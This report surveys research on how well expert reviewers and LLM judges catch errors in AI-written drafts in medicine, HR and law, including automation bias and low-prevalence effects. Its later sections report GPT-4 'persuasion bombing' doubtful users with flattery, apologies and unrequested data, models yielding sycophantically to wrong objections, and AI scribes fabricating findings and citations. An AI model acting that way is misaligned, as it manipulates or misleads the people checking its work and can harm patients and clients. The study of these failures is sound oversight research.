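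SAP's results show how averages can hide the same problem. For GPT-4's replies, the expert's average score for truthfulness was 4.41 out of 5, and G-Eval, one of the judges, averaged 4.80. Afzal and colleagues concluded that judges of this kind come very close to human evaluation on average. But a deployer also needs the judge to give low scores to the same replies as the expert. Afzal and colleagues measured this with a rank correlation, which is 1 if both put the replies in the same order and 0 if the orders are unrelated. For GPT-4's replies, the correlation was 0.45 for truthfulness and only 0.14 for readability.

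This may be partly because most of GPT-4's replies scored well, which leaves little to rank. But that can't explain why the expert's average usability score for ChatGPT's replies was 3.32 while G-Eval's was 4.67. An HR department that relied on G-Eval would have considered the answers much more usable than its own expert did.

### Judges that approve what experts failed

The most direct way to test whether a judge notices faults is to give it only faulty answers. Ajmal M., Roy and colleagues (2026), in *CLExEval*, did this with medical diagnoses. They took 40 published cases of rare conditions and made five versions of each, with progressively fewer clues. Two models, GPT-4o-mini and HuatuoGPT-o1-8B, diagnosed every version and explained their reasoning. Two licensed doctors and two senior medical interns then scored the answers on seven dimensions, including the diagnosis itself, the handling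 of alternative diagnoses and the clarity of the writing. This took an estimated 1,000 hours.

The researchers collected 142 failures, where the human score was at most 0.25 out of 1. They gave four judges these failures along with the full case, the rubric and the correct diagnosis, and counted a judge's score of 0.75 or more as approval.

| Judge | Kind of model | Failures approved |
|---|---|---|
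| GPT-4o-mini | Small, general | 68 of 142 (47.9%) |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | Small, trained to reason in steps | 80 of 141 (56.7%) |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Small, general | 126 of 142 (88.7%) |
| HuatuoGPT-o1-8B | Small, trained for medicine | 138 of 138 (100%) |

The totals differ because two judges returned some unusable scores. In one case, the correct diagnosis was a blockage at the exit of the stomach. The model's reasoning mentioned signs of this, but its final diagnosis was a blockage further along, in the small intestine. The human experts gave the model's diagnosis zero, while automated judges gave it full marks.

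The 142 failures come from all seven dimensions, so they don't show that GPT-4o-mini accepted half of all wrong diagnoses. It approved only 15.5% of the failures on the diagnosis itself, but 97.0% of those on the treatment of alternatives. The judge had the correct diagnosis to compare with the answer, but no list of the alternatives a good doctor would have considered, and a fluent list was apparently enough for approval. Llama approved 81.0% of the wrong diagnoses even though it had the correct ones.

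The test did not measure false alarms, so a judge that rejected everything would have scored perfectly. The cases were much harder than routine ones. Two of the judges, GPT-4o-mini and HuatuoGPT, also scored their own answers, rating them 0.05 and 0.10 points higher, respectively, than the other judges did. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), a review of the field, warns that a judge may share the failings of the model it evaluates. A deployer can reduce this risk by choosing a judge from a different company, although models with similar training may still make similar mistakes.

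All four judges are weak by current standards. *Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI* (2026) tested stronger ones, comparing Claude, GPT-5 and Gemini with physicians on five clinical tasks. They were generally closer to the physicians than open-source models were. On emergency room cases, Claude agreed with physicians' scores 91% of the time, while physicians agreed with each other 67% of the time. On difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, GPT-5 reached 87% agreement, compared with 95% among physicians.

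None of the three models matched the physicians on all five tasks, and they also disagreed with one another. On a set of landmark diagnostic cases, Gemini agreed with the physicians 68% of the time, but Claude and GPT-5 did so only about 30% of the time. GPT-5's scores there averaged 15 points lower than the physicians', so a strong model can be too harsh a judge. The study also measured agreement with a form of kappa and found the same pattern. Stronger models have come out since and may have closed some of these gaps. But a deployer that picks a judge on its general reputation could still end up with one that agrees with experts only about 30% of the time, and would find this out only by comparing the judge with its own experts.

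Judges are far more dependable on narrow questions. In *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026), GPT-5.1 judges did tasks such as listing the diagnoses in an answer, finding a diagnosis's position in that list, and identifying whether a clinician's argument had made a model change its answer. An experienced clinician checked the results and found that at least 95% of what each judge reported was correct, and that each judge caught at least 96% of what it should have reported. The answers to these questions are in the text, whereas deciding whether reasoning is sound requires medical judgment. SAP's results suggest the same pattern: G-Eval, which could compare responses with a reference answer, tracked the expert better on truthfulness than on readability.

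This suggests that experts should break their criteria into factual questions wherever they can. The returns manager could ask a judge whether a reply promises a refund and whether the customer described a fault, then use code to compare the answers. These studies didn't test how much of an expert's judgment such questions can capture. They probably can't capture tone or good sense, so the manager would still have to read some replies herself.

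### When a score doesn't lead to a fix

A deployer with a reliable score still knows only that something is wrong. For *Results-Actionability Gap*, van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues (2026) interviewed 19 people who build products on large language models in fields such as healthcare, law and education. The interviewees were mostly designers, engineers, researchers and data scientists, and 15 described working with domain experts on evaluation. Seventeen of the 19 had trouble turning their results into improvements.

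One interviewee's company measured groundedness, meaning whether the source documents support an answer, partly because colleagues objected to this measure least. "If we get a groundedness score of 0.5, what do we do?" the interviewee asked. The developers had no plan beyond watching for trends, and nobody would say whether a bad score would lead the company to withdraw the product.

Sometimes a finding is too vague to act on. A young woman who tested a training chatbot found it patronising, which had not occurred to the team. They accepted the criticism but didn't know whether to change the tone, the length of the replies or the whole course of the conversation. In other cases the finding is precise, but the problem it describes has too many possible causes. A wrong answer may come from the prompt, the model, its settings, the search that fetches the source documents, or several of these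 together. One interviewee said his team sometimes found it easier to start over.

The search based on OpenAI's software in SAP's chatbot found the designated policy article for only 11% of questions, but the HR expert still gave GPT-4's answers good scores. The researchers confirmed with HR experts that an article counted as wrong often contained enough to answer the question, because the company's collection held many near-identical versions of the same article, for example for different regions. An engineer who saw only the 11% might have spent months working on the search instead of cleaning up the collection.

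Van der Maden and colleagues recommend having experts explain why an output fails as well as mark it. They also advise teams to decide early what is most likely to go wrong, how they would notice and what they could adjust, and then to change one thing at a time. Cho's physics agent shows why the last step matters, since he changed two instructions at once and can't say which change stopped the praise.

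These recommendations come from what interviewees said had worked for them, and nobody has compared teams that follow them with teams that don't, but they take little effort to try. The returns manager could write "the prompt doesn't say what to do when a gift was bought in a sale" beside a failed reply instead of "2 out of 5", and whoever maintains the prompt would know which line to add.

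## Reviewing drafts one at a time: what experts catch and miss

Even when a deployer has a good rubric and a judge to apply it, a qualified person usually still reads each draft before it goes to a patient or a court. This review protects people only if the reviewer notices the errors. The simulation with seeded errors mentioned in the first section provides the clearest measurement of how often reviewers notice them.

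### Four planted errors

Biro and colleagues (2025) gave 20 primary care physicians in the Baltimore-Washington area 18 patient messages, each with an AI-written reply to edit and send. Four replies contained an error, which Medical Economics describes as follows:

- a typo in the name of a medication
- outdated guidance on COVID-19 vaccination
- a failure to recognise urgent signs of a possible blood clot
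- a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, treated as a stomach bug

According to epocrates, a medical reference service, 13 to 15 of the 20 physicians failed to deal properly with any given error. The ketoacidosis reply was among the worst results, with only five physicians flagging it. PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* reports that the average physician missed 66.6% of the faulty drafts and only one dealt properly with all four.

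Between 35% and 45% of the physicians sent each faulty draft unedited. Since at least 65% missed each error, at least four of the 20 must have edited each faulty draft without correcting the error. A deployer that assumes edited drafts have been checked would therefore overestimate how well its reviewers catch errors.

Afterwards, 90% of the physicians called the drafts trustworthy and 75% called them safe to use. Slightly fewer, 70%, called them accurate.

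Four errors are too few to support a general catch rate, since a different four might have given a very different figure. The patients were also fictitious, so the physicians had no history with them and nobody would come to harm. But more than a fifth of the drafts contained errors, probably far more than in a real inbox. Biro and colleagues suspect that the physicians' attention faded because most drafts were fine. If so, it could fade further where errors are rarer.

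### When the reviewer already knows the case

In a study of emergency discharge notes, reviewers did much better with one fabrication. For *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation* (Song, Park and colleagues, 2025), six emergency physicians in Seoul wrote notes for 50 past cases in a simulated record system. After an hour's break, they edited AI drafts for the same cases. The drafts came from a small Llama 3-based model that the researchers had trained further on medical text.

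An audit of the 50 drafts found one fabrication and six omissions. The fabrication described a splint and a dressing that nobody had applied. Five of the six physicians removed it, and the least experienced one left it in.

That is a catch rate of 83%, but it is based on only six decisions about a single error. The physicians also had the advantage of having written their own note on the same patient earlier that day. A doctor who had just treated the patient would have a similar advantage, but a nurse clearing a shared inbox would not.

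The omissions are harder to interpret. Song and colleagues checked whether the notes physicians had written without AI contained the missing items, and 21 of the 36 relevant notes also left them out. They take this as a sign that the items weren't very important. But in the other 15 notes, a physician had thought the item worth recording. The audit didn't cover whether those physicians put it back when they edited the draft, so the study gives no catch rate for omissions.

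Editing made the notes more concise, but it may also have removed useful material. Three other physicians, who didn't know which notes had been edited, rated the raw drafts slightly higher than the edited notes for completeness (4.34 against 4.23 out of 5) and correctness (4.45 against 4.38). These differences are small, and the raters didn't agree closely on correctness.

Experts do best when finding errors is their only task. *Agentic artificial intelligence in radiology workflow* describes a test with 200 radiology reports containing deliberately inserted errors. Senior radiologists caught 89.3% of the errors, and less senior colleagues caught 80.0%. Some of the errors were spelling mistakes or confusions of left and right, which are easier to spot than a wrong diagnosis.

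Human review also works well on dictated notes. *For the record* (O'Kane, Stonehouse-Smith and colleagues, 2026), a review of voice technology in clinics, reports that human review cut clinically significant errors in notes produced by speech recognition software from 63.6% to 7.8%. When this software gets a word wrong, the result often makes no sense in its sentence. Human review may not work as well on a language model's drafts, because the model's mistakes usually fit the sentence.

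### What clinicians change in real notes

Studies of live work show what clinicians notice and edit, but they can't show what everyone missed. At the University of California, Davis, 31 physicians used an AI scribe, which listens to a visit and drafts the note, for two months in 2024. The scribe produced 7,545 notes, and Taylor, Jost and colleagues (2026), in *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, collected the physicians' ratings of 356 of them.

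The physicians reported omissions in 18% of the rated notes and fabrications in 11.5%. Another 9.3% contained a real statement that the scribe had misattributed or included by accident. In 19 notes (5.3%), the physician thought an error could cause serious harm if left uncorrected. One draft told a patient to start aspirin for ankle pain, which was not the plan. Another left out the patient's account of weight loss and fatigue.

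The true error rate could well be higher, because these are only the errors that physicians noticed when asked to look, typically about four hours after the visit. The physicians were also volunteers, and most rated fewer notes than the researchers requested.

In their everyday editing, the average share of words changed ranged from 1.9% for one physician to 69.3% for another. Specialties need different things from a note, but the reviewers' habits probably explain part of that range. Of the notes with editing data, physicians left 14.9% unchanged. Many of those may have been fine, since two thirds of the rated notes had no reported problem.

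Guo, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?*, looked at the edits themselves. They compared drafts with finished versions for 200 notes by 73 clinicians at the University of California, Irvine, who used two commercial scribes. The researchers sorted 713 edits by subject, and one edit could count under several:

| Subject of the edit | Share of edits |
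|---|---|
| Tests, procedures and orders | 40.0% |
| Symptoms | 30.3% |
| Medication | 27.3% |
| Diagnosis | 25.9% |
| How certain a statement sounds | 4.1% |
| Empathy, rapport or politeness | 3.1% |

One draft gave the dose of Keppra, an epilepsy drug, as "one pump" twice a day, and the clinician changed it to 500 mg. Insertions made up 31% of clinicians' individual wording changes, so reviewers do notice some of what is missing.

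The sample included only notes that clinicians had edited, and the researchers compared each draft with the finished note rather than with the visit. The comparison therefore shows where clinicians focused their editing, but not which errors they missed. The few edits to tone could mean that the tone was usually fine or that clinicians left problems with it uncorrected.

### Why omissions are hard to see

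An expert reviewing a draft can see a wrong dose and question it, but nothing in the draft shows that an allergy was left out. Williams (2026), in *From Process to Evidence*, makes this point about legal drafts. A lawyer can check a quotation against the judgment, but can find a missing precedent only by redoing the research. *Retrieval, not hallucinations, will be the limiting factor* (2026) argues the same for summaries of patient records. A complete check would mean reading the whole record, which is the work the summary was supposed to save.

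The measurements only partly support this argument. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, point out that Biro's physicians caught omissions about as often as factual errors, at a quarter to a third of each. LLM judges did show a large difference. Fox and colleagues gave eight judge designs a clinical note and a flawed copy, and measured how often each judge scored the flawed copy lower, which would happen 50% of the time by guessing. The judges did so 79% to 94% of the time when the copy contained added or altered content, but only 50% to 63% of the time when something was missing.

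Biro's simulation included only four planted errors, too few to establish that people find both kinds equally hard to catch. In another small study, Bedi, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *CARE*, had clinicians do 75 reviews of AI summaries. Without help from software, the clinicians found 50.4% of the omissions. Fox and colleagues consider this figure optimistic because the clinicians had the source text beside them.

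Whether a reviewer notices an omission probably depends largely on whether something prompts them to expect the missing item. In the ketoacidosis case, the patient's message described textbook signs, and physicians are trained to know what a reply to such a message should contain. A reviewer has no such prompt when the missing item is an old allergy noted deep in a long record.

Clinicians can often recognise an omission once someone points it out. *OmitEHR* (2026) tested software that lists possible omissions from AI-written hospital summaries. Two clinicians reviewed the lists independently, and for 24 of 25 summaries they both confirmed at least one of the same omissions. Similarly, the returns manager who had trouble with her refund rule could settle each exception as soon as a customer raised it.

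Even without software, reviewers can check drafts against their own list of likely omissions. *Clinical AI Scribes in primary care* found that AI scribes most often left out social and psychological context, normal findings, and patient-reported symptoms. It suggests that clinicians who can't check everything should check for these omissions first.

Expert reviewers still shouldn't neglect fabrications. O'Kane and colleagues cite work in which omissions were more common than fabrications, but 44% of fabricated sentences could have caused major harm, compared with 16.7% of omissions.

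### Statements that conflict with the record

Experts miss some false statements even when they read carefully, because the statements are exactly what they would expect. *Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries* gives an example from simulated patient records. In one AI summary, the stated reason for raising a patient's diabetes medication was "worsening control", which is a common reason to raise a dose. The rater found the error by reading the full record, which showed that the clinician had raised the dose because the patient had tolerated the lower one. The repeat blood test that would show control hadn't been done yet.

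Other errors are just as hard to see in the draft. *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review* describes a summary that called a patient's narrowed heart valve "severe" when the record said "moderate", which could lead a doctor to choose the wrong treatment. In *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries*, a GPT summary reported a negative result on an eye-movement test for dizziness as positive.

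Medical knowledge is of limited use here and may even make the error more convincing. An expert who reads quickly compares a statement with what usually happens, which is also what a language model tends to write, so the expert can learn only from the record that this patient was different.

Reviewers can sometimes catch errors from memory, without checking the record. In *One note in three*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) ran the same 142 consultations through three commercial scribes. Two of the three added physical examinations to notes for telephone calls. In one call, the clinician said they couldn't examine the patient, but the note still contained an examination section describing the rash. The clinician who made the call could catch this immediately, but a colleague who read the note a month later would probably assume a doctor had seen the rash.

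### Citations to cases that don't exist

AI-invented court cases still reach the courts, although they should be easy for lawyers to catch with searchable databases of judgments and tools that check citations automatically. Damien Charlotin, a law lecturer in Paris, keeps a public list of court decisions about AI-invented material. He had found an estimated 712 by late December 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). The software vendor Vaquill reports that the list had reached 2,184 cases by 10 October 2026, 1,492 of them in the United States.

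Qualified lawyers file such material, as do people without a lawyer. Lou and Shin (2026), in *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering*, mention fabrications in filings by prominent law firms as late as April 2026. In July, Human Resources Director's *Lawyer's fake citations draw sanctions in retaliation appeal* (2026) reported that an appeal court had sanctioned a lawyer over fake citations, which it suspected came from AI, and had referred the lawyer for possible discipline.

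A federal judge in Delaware found that three lawyers had broken conduct rules over a brief that cited authorities invented by AI. The judge imposed $3,000 sanctions on two of them, according to Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared*. The third, who was local counsel, said he had received the brief at the last minute but accepted responsibility for its errors. Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K* reports that another federal judge, in New York, imposed sanctions that ended a case and ordered the lawyer responsible to pay nearly $39,000 to the lawyers who had uncovered the false citations.

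Even a trained lawyer has to look up each citation, because an invented case with a believable name and date resembles thousands of real cases the lawyer has never read. These lawyers could have found the fault, but evidently nobody checked the citations properly before filing.

The court cases don't show how often lawyers catch invented citations, because nobody knows how many they remove before filing. The number of cases is also rising partly because AI use is rising. Williams notes that existing studies measure how often legal tools fail, but not how likely someone is to catch the failure.

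Courts have responded by telling filers to check. A New York policy in force since June 2026 offers judges a model rule under which filers must "independently ensure" that a document contains no fabricated material. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) mentions another court's rule requiring filers to verify that authorities "exist and are accurately cited". A database search can show whether a case exists. Confirming that it supports the argument takes longer, because someone has to read it, and neither check will reveal a precedent that the draft left out.

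### How many faulty drafts go out

A deployer can estimate the result of all this with one formula:

faulty drafts sent = number of drafts × error rate × (1 − catch rate)

Suppose an assistant writes 1,000 drafts, 20 of them (2%) are faulty, and reviewers catch one third of the faulty ones, about the rate in Biro's simulation. The reviewers stop about seven faulty drafts and let about 13 go out, so they read roughly 150 drafts for each one they stop. If they also needlessly change 5% of the 980 sound drafts, that adds 49 false alarms.

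The deployer could try to improve the reviewers or the assistant:

| Situation | Error rate | Catch rate | Faulty drafts sent per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 2% | 33% | 13.3 |
| Reviewers catch twice as many faults | 2% | 67% | 6.7 |
| Assistant makes half as many faults | 1% | 33% | 6.7 |
| Both improvements | 1% | 67% | 3.3 |
| Better assistant, but reviewers catch nothing | 1% | 0% | 10.0 |

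If reviewers catch a third of the faults, doubling that catch rate reduces the faults that get through by as much as halving the assistant's error rate. Reviewers may become less attentive when an assistant improves, and the last row covers that case. Even if they stop catching anything, fewer faults get through with half the error rate than before.

The better reviewers are at catching faults, the further their catch rate can fall. If 2% of 1,000 drafts are faulty and reviewers catch 80% of those, four faulty drafts go out. If the error rate then halves but the catch rate falls to 50%, five go out, one more than before the assistant improved.

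The average catch rate can also mislead when some faults are much harder to spot than others. Suppose ten of the 20 faulty drafts have misspelled names, and reviewers catch eight of them. The other ten have omissions, and reviewers catch two. Ten faulty drafts go out. An upgrade that removes every misspelling halves the error rate, but eight drafts with omissions still go out. A deployer should therefore do the calculation separately for each serious kind of fault.

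It also has to decide what counts as a fault. In the census of three scribes, Fox and colleagues found that between 28% and 97% of a sample of notes contained a verified failure, depending on how strict the standard was. The error rate and the catch rate have to use the same standard, or the formula's result is meaningless.

If 5.3% of the 7,545 notes at UC Davis had a potentially serious error, that would be about 400 notes in two months. If physicians caught a third of them, about 270 would remain in patients' records, and if they caught 80%, about 80 would. Nobody measured the catch rate there, so these figures only illustrate how much the number of remaining errors depends on it.

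The available catch rates are patchy, and most come from medicine:

| Type of fault | How well reviewers catch it | Evidence | What remains unmeasured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong fact | 25% to 35% when answering messages; 80% to 89% when proofreading for mixed errors | epocrates, on primary care physicians in a simulated inbox; *Agentic artificial intelligence in radiology workflow*, on radiologists checking reports with seeded errors | The catch rate in live work |
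| Tone or policy breach | Unknown | Guo and colleagues found few edits to tone in live visit notes from two commercial scribes, but did not count missed problems | Any catch rate, for tone or for policy |
| Fabrication | Five of six reviewers removed one they could recognise from the case; lawyers sometimes miss invented citations | Song and colleagues, on emergency physicians in a simulation with a Llama 3 model; the court cases | How many invented citations lawyers remove before filing |
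| Omission | A quarter to a half | Fox and colleagues, on the physicians in Biro's simulation; Bedi and colleagues, on clinicians comparing summaries by Llama 3.3 with the source | The catch rate in law, and for facts missing from their proper place but mentioned elsewhere in a note |
| Conflict with the record | Unknown; reviewers can find it by comparing the draft with the record | *Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries*, on clinicians rating summaries of simulated records | How often reviewers open the record in daily work, and how many conflicts they find when they do |

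## Why expertise does not prevent acceptance of a wrong answer

Most of the physicians in Biro's simulation let the ketoacidosis reply through, although they had presumably all learned to recognise the condition. Research suggests three causes. Seeing a suggestion first pulls experts' judgment towards it, rare errors are easier to miss, and an assistant that defends its answer fluently may wear down someone who doubts it. The evidence on suggestions is the most direct, but much of it comes from studies of medical images rather than text.

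### A suggestion seen first

Anchoring is psychologists' term for the pull of an initial figure or opinion. *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists each read 50 mammograms and assigned every one a category on BI-RADS, a standard scale that helps doctors decide what to do next. For each mammogram, they saw a category suggested by what looked like an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

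| Radiologists | Accuracy with a correct suggestion | Accuracy with a wrong suggestion | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (11) | 79.7% | 19.8% | 59.9 points |
| Moderately experienced (11) | 81.3% | 24.8% | 56.5 points |
| Very experienced (5) | 82.3% | 45.5% | 36.8 points |

The very experienced radiologists in RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023) averaged more than 15 years in the job. They and the two other groups did about equally well when the AI's suggestion was correct. A hospital that tested its radiologists only on those cases would not learn which of them would reject a wrong suggestion.

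The experiment did not use a language model or any other AI. The researchers chose the suggestions, which the radiologists believed came from a new product. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of how AI affects doctors' reasoning, adds that 12 errors in 40 is far more than systems in clinical use make, and that the readings had no consequences for patients. Every mammogram came with a suggestion, so the table doesn't show how the radiologists would have done alone. Part of each difference may come from correct suggestions helping rather than wrong ones doing harm.

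Another study in Sánchez's review did include unaided reading. Ten breast-screening readers in Britain's National Health Service examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. On the cases where the AI had missed a cancer, the readers' median catch rate was 71% when they worked alone and 39% with the AI. No wrong suggestion misled them here, so the lack of a prompt seems to have reassured them. A draft that leaves out a symptom might reassure a nurse in the same way. The study was small, though, and the researchers deliberately included many AI errors.

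Experts seem to trust computers no more than they trust other experts. Sánchez cites an experiment in which physicians received the same incorrect advice, attributed to either an AI or a human expert, and their accuracy suffered about equally. Warning reviewers that AI makes mistakes may therefore not be enough, since they would probably also follow a colleague's confident error.

### Planted errors in a language model's advice

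A trial in Pakistan tested whether the same thing happens with a real language model's written advice. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports on 44 physicians who took part between June and August 2025. All had completed 20 hours of training on what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult GPT-4o's recommendations alongside their usual resources. Half had the original recommendations, and half had versions with deliberate errors in three of the cases.

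Three doctors scored the answers without knowing which group each physician was in. According to the trial's registration, *Trust or Verify?* (Akhtar and colleagues, 2025), physicians earned points for plausible diagnoses, the findings that supported or opposed each one, their top diagnosis and sensible next steps. So a physician who reasoned well could still earn points after settling on the wrong diagnosis.

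Physicians with error-free advice averaged 84.9%, and those with flawed advice averaged 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The gap for the top diagnosis alone was 18.3 points.

These averages cover all six cases, although the advice was wrong in only three. If the two groups did equally well on the other three, the physicians with flawed advice scored about 28 points lower on each case where the advice was wrong. Consultation was also optional, and NEJM Clinician reports that about 70% of participants in both groups chose it. The rest never read the advice, so the harm to those who did was probably greater than the average suggests.

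GPT-4o is an old model, but this matters less than usual because the researchers planted the errors themselves. A bigger limitation is that no group worked without GPT-4o, so the trial can't show whether partly wrong advice is worse than none. As Sánchez points out, the trial also had no untrained group. It shows that physicians with 20 hours of training could still be misled, but the training may have reduced the errors' effect.

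Sánchez suggests that experts struggle to reject wrong advice because checking a written diagnosis takes much the same reasoning as making one. By contrast, when software marks a spot on an image, a radiologist can check it by looking at the spot. Nobody has tested this explanation directly, but it would also account for experts ignoring good advice, since people who can't easily tell good advice from bad will probably make both mistakes. In another trial that Sánchez describes, GPT-4 alone scored a median of 92% on difficult cases, while physicians scored 76% with access to it and 74% without.

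### What happens when errors become rare

People searching for something miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which visual search researchers call the low-prevalence effect. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes the original experiment by Wolfe and colleagues, in which people missed 7% of targets when targets were present in 50% of searches, and 30% when they were present in 1%.

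Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, found the same effect in a working hospital. Over nine months, they slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into the normal screening workload, slowly enough that cancer stayed rare. Six radiologists later read all 100 in a separate session, where half the cases had cancer. Radiologists missed a much higher percentage of these cancers during routine screening than in that session.

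*Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* points out that a mammogram stays on the screen until the radiologist chooses to move on. An AI draft does too, so a fault that a reviewer misses was visible the whole time, unlike a brief flash that a guard misses on a monitor.

*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) explains the effect with signal detection theory. The theory separates sensitivity, which is how well people can tell a target from everything else, from the criterion, which is how much evidence they need before reporting a target (not a scoring criterion in a rubric). When targets become rare, sensitivity stays roughly the same, but people demand more evidence.

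Suppose a nurse reviews 1,000 drafts, 10 of them faulty. Her suspicion of the drafts follows a bell curve and averages two standard deviations higher for the faulty drafts than for the sound ones.

| Where she sets the bar | Faulty drafts caught | Sound drafts wrongly flagged | Total mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halfway between the two averages | 8.4 of 10 | 157 of 990 | about 159 |
| One standard deviation higher | 5 of 10 | 23 of 990 | about 28 |

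She is equally able to recognise a fault in both rows. Raising her threshold for questioning a reply leads to far fewer mistakes, which would make sense if all mistakes were equally bad. But sending the wrong reply to a patient with a blood clot is much worse than needlessly rechecking a sound one.

Medical training doesn't seem to prevent the shift. Caruso and colleagues cite earlier studies in which radiologists and airport security officers were affected much as novices were. Telling reviewers to slow down may not help much either. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven attempted remedies, including forcing slower responses and searching in pairs. The only one that improved detection was inserting bursts of frequent targets and telling people how they had done, which also increased false alarms.

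The effect is one reason to expect overseers to catch a smaller share of faults as an assistant improves. At Wolfe's miss rates, people checking 1,000 items would miss 35 of 500 targets (7%) when targets are frequent, and 3 of 10 (30%) when they are rare. Fewer faults would get through in total, but each fault would be over four times as likely to be missed.

It is still uncertain whether the effect applies to reviewing text. Caruso and colleagues combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications, in which people searched medical images, simulated baggage, objects, shapes or letters of the alphabet. None of these tasks resembles checking correspondence for mistakes.

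The effect also depends on feedback. In experiments that Caruso and colleagues describe, novices and experts looked for abnormal blood cells. Both groups demanded more evidence for rare cells only when they were told whether each answer was right. In some sorting tasks without feedback, people did the opposite and began counting milder examples as targets. A nurse who approves a draft seldom hears whether it was faulty, so she might keep her standard as faults become rare, or start objecting to trivial ones.

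The closest test with text and figures used an AI reviewer instead of people. In *Counting the Bandages* (2026), Claude Sonnet 5.5 checked short financial briefs about three companies and could look up lines in the companies' published accounts. It reviewed 25 faulty briefs at each limit on lookups and caught none of the planted errors with no lookups, 32% with one, 48% with three and 100% with nine. The test did not measure human attention, but it shows how much a catch rate can depend on checking the source. If people check the source less often once an assistant seems reliable, they will miss more errors even if they read every draft as carefully as before.

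### When the assistant defends its answer

An expert who does suspect a mistake may ask the assistant about it. Researchers from MIT, Harvard and the University of Warwick studied how GPT-4 responded to such questions from 72 employees of Boston Consulting Group (BCG), a management consultancy. The consultants used GPT-4 to analyse a fictitious company's clothing brands and recommend one for investment, according to Walsh's *How generative AI 'persuasion bombs' users*. The researchers logged 4,339 prompts and classified the tactics in GPT-4's replies.

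When consultants questioned a recommendation, GPT-4 usually defended it, and more intensely the harder they pushed. It first added statistics and other information in support of its answer. If the consultant persisted, the replies included apologies, flattery and promises of more effort, but the conclusion stayed the same. Further questions brought a wider mix of arguments, until the conversation resembled a sales pitch. The researchers call this "persuasion bombing" and group the tactics under Aristotle's three kinds of appeal:

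| Appeal | What GPT-4's replies did |
|---|---|
| Credibility (ethos) | Apologised for errors but presented them as minor, displayed calculations, or blamed the user for not providing data |
| Logic (logos) | Compared options with precise-looking figures and reframed the analysis to support the original conclusion |
| Emotion (pathos) | Copied the user's wording, praised their judgment and used "we" to suggest a partnership |

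MIT Sloan Management Review's *Validating LLM Output?* adds that GPT-4 sometimes produced large amounts of data and analysis that nobody had requested. Every new figure gives the reviewer another thing to check, so a consultant who began with one doubt could end up with a dozen claims to verify and less time to do it.

Accounts of the study differ on its size. *LLMs Are Manipulating Users with Rhetorical Tricks* (Stackpole, 2026) reports 244 consultants. Walsh describes the 72 as those who tried to validate GPT-4's output, so 244 may be the total number of participants.

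The study is better evidence of what GPT-4 wrote than of how its replies affected the consultants. One of the researchers told Walsh that people are persuaded "or just simply beaten down enough" to accept the output. But Walsh does not say how many consultants accepted it, and showing that the rhetoric was the cause would require a comparison with plainer replies. The consultants were also working on an invented company and had no client to answer to.

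Downes (2026), a writer on education and technology, objects that GPT-4 dates from 2023 and doubts that the business case has a single correct answer. He also argues that a model asked to validate its answer will defend it, as a person would. This is a fair point about requests such as "can you justify this?", which invite a defence, but it is less convincing when the user has pointed out a specific inconsistency and the reply contains an apology followed by the same conclusion.

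Other models have the opposite fault and yield to almost any objection. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* tested 21 versions of eight models on 61 published hospital cases. After a model chose a diagnosis, the researchers gave it a clinician's argument for a different one. Sometimes the model was wrong and the argument supported the correct diagnosis, and sometimes the model was right and the argument supported a plausible but incorrect one.

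| Model | Gave way when the clinician was right | Gave way when the clinician was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100.0% | 97.0% |
| GPT-5 without extra reasoning | 86.4% | 45.7% |
| GPT-5 with extra reasoning | 26.3% to 27.5% | 5.6% to 7.3% |

A clinician learns almost nothing when GPT-4o gives way to a challenge, because it does so whether or not the clinician is right. Agreement from GPT-5 with extra reasoning is more informative. Suppose a clinician challenges it 200 times and is right half the time. At roughly the rates in the table, GPT-5 would give way 27 times when the clinician was right and 6 times when the clinician was wrong, so the clinician would be right in 82% of the cases where it gave way. In the 167 cases where it kept its answer, the clinician would be wrong in only 94, or 56%, so an unchanged answer is little better than chance as evidence that the clinician is wrong.

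An expert who states a mistaken opinion without explaining it can get more agreement from an AI assistant than one who gives reasons. Claude Sonnet 4.5 abandoned a correct diagnosis 73.9% of the time when the clinician merely asserted a wrong one, compared with 42.9% when the clinician gave reasons for it.

These models are newer than the one in the BCG study, though newer ones have since replaced them. The test shows that they differ greatly in how readily they change an answer when challenged. It doesn't show whether people give in when a model keeps defending its answer, because the arguments came from a script and nobody measured whether the replies changed a real clinician's mind. Whether the model gives way or not, the expert can't settle the disagreement by continuing the conversation. Walsh recommends checking facts outside the chat, which for a nurse would mean opening the patient's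 record.

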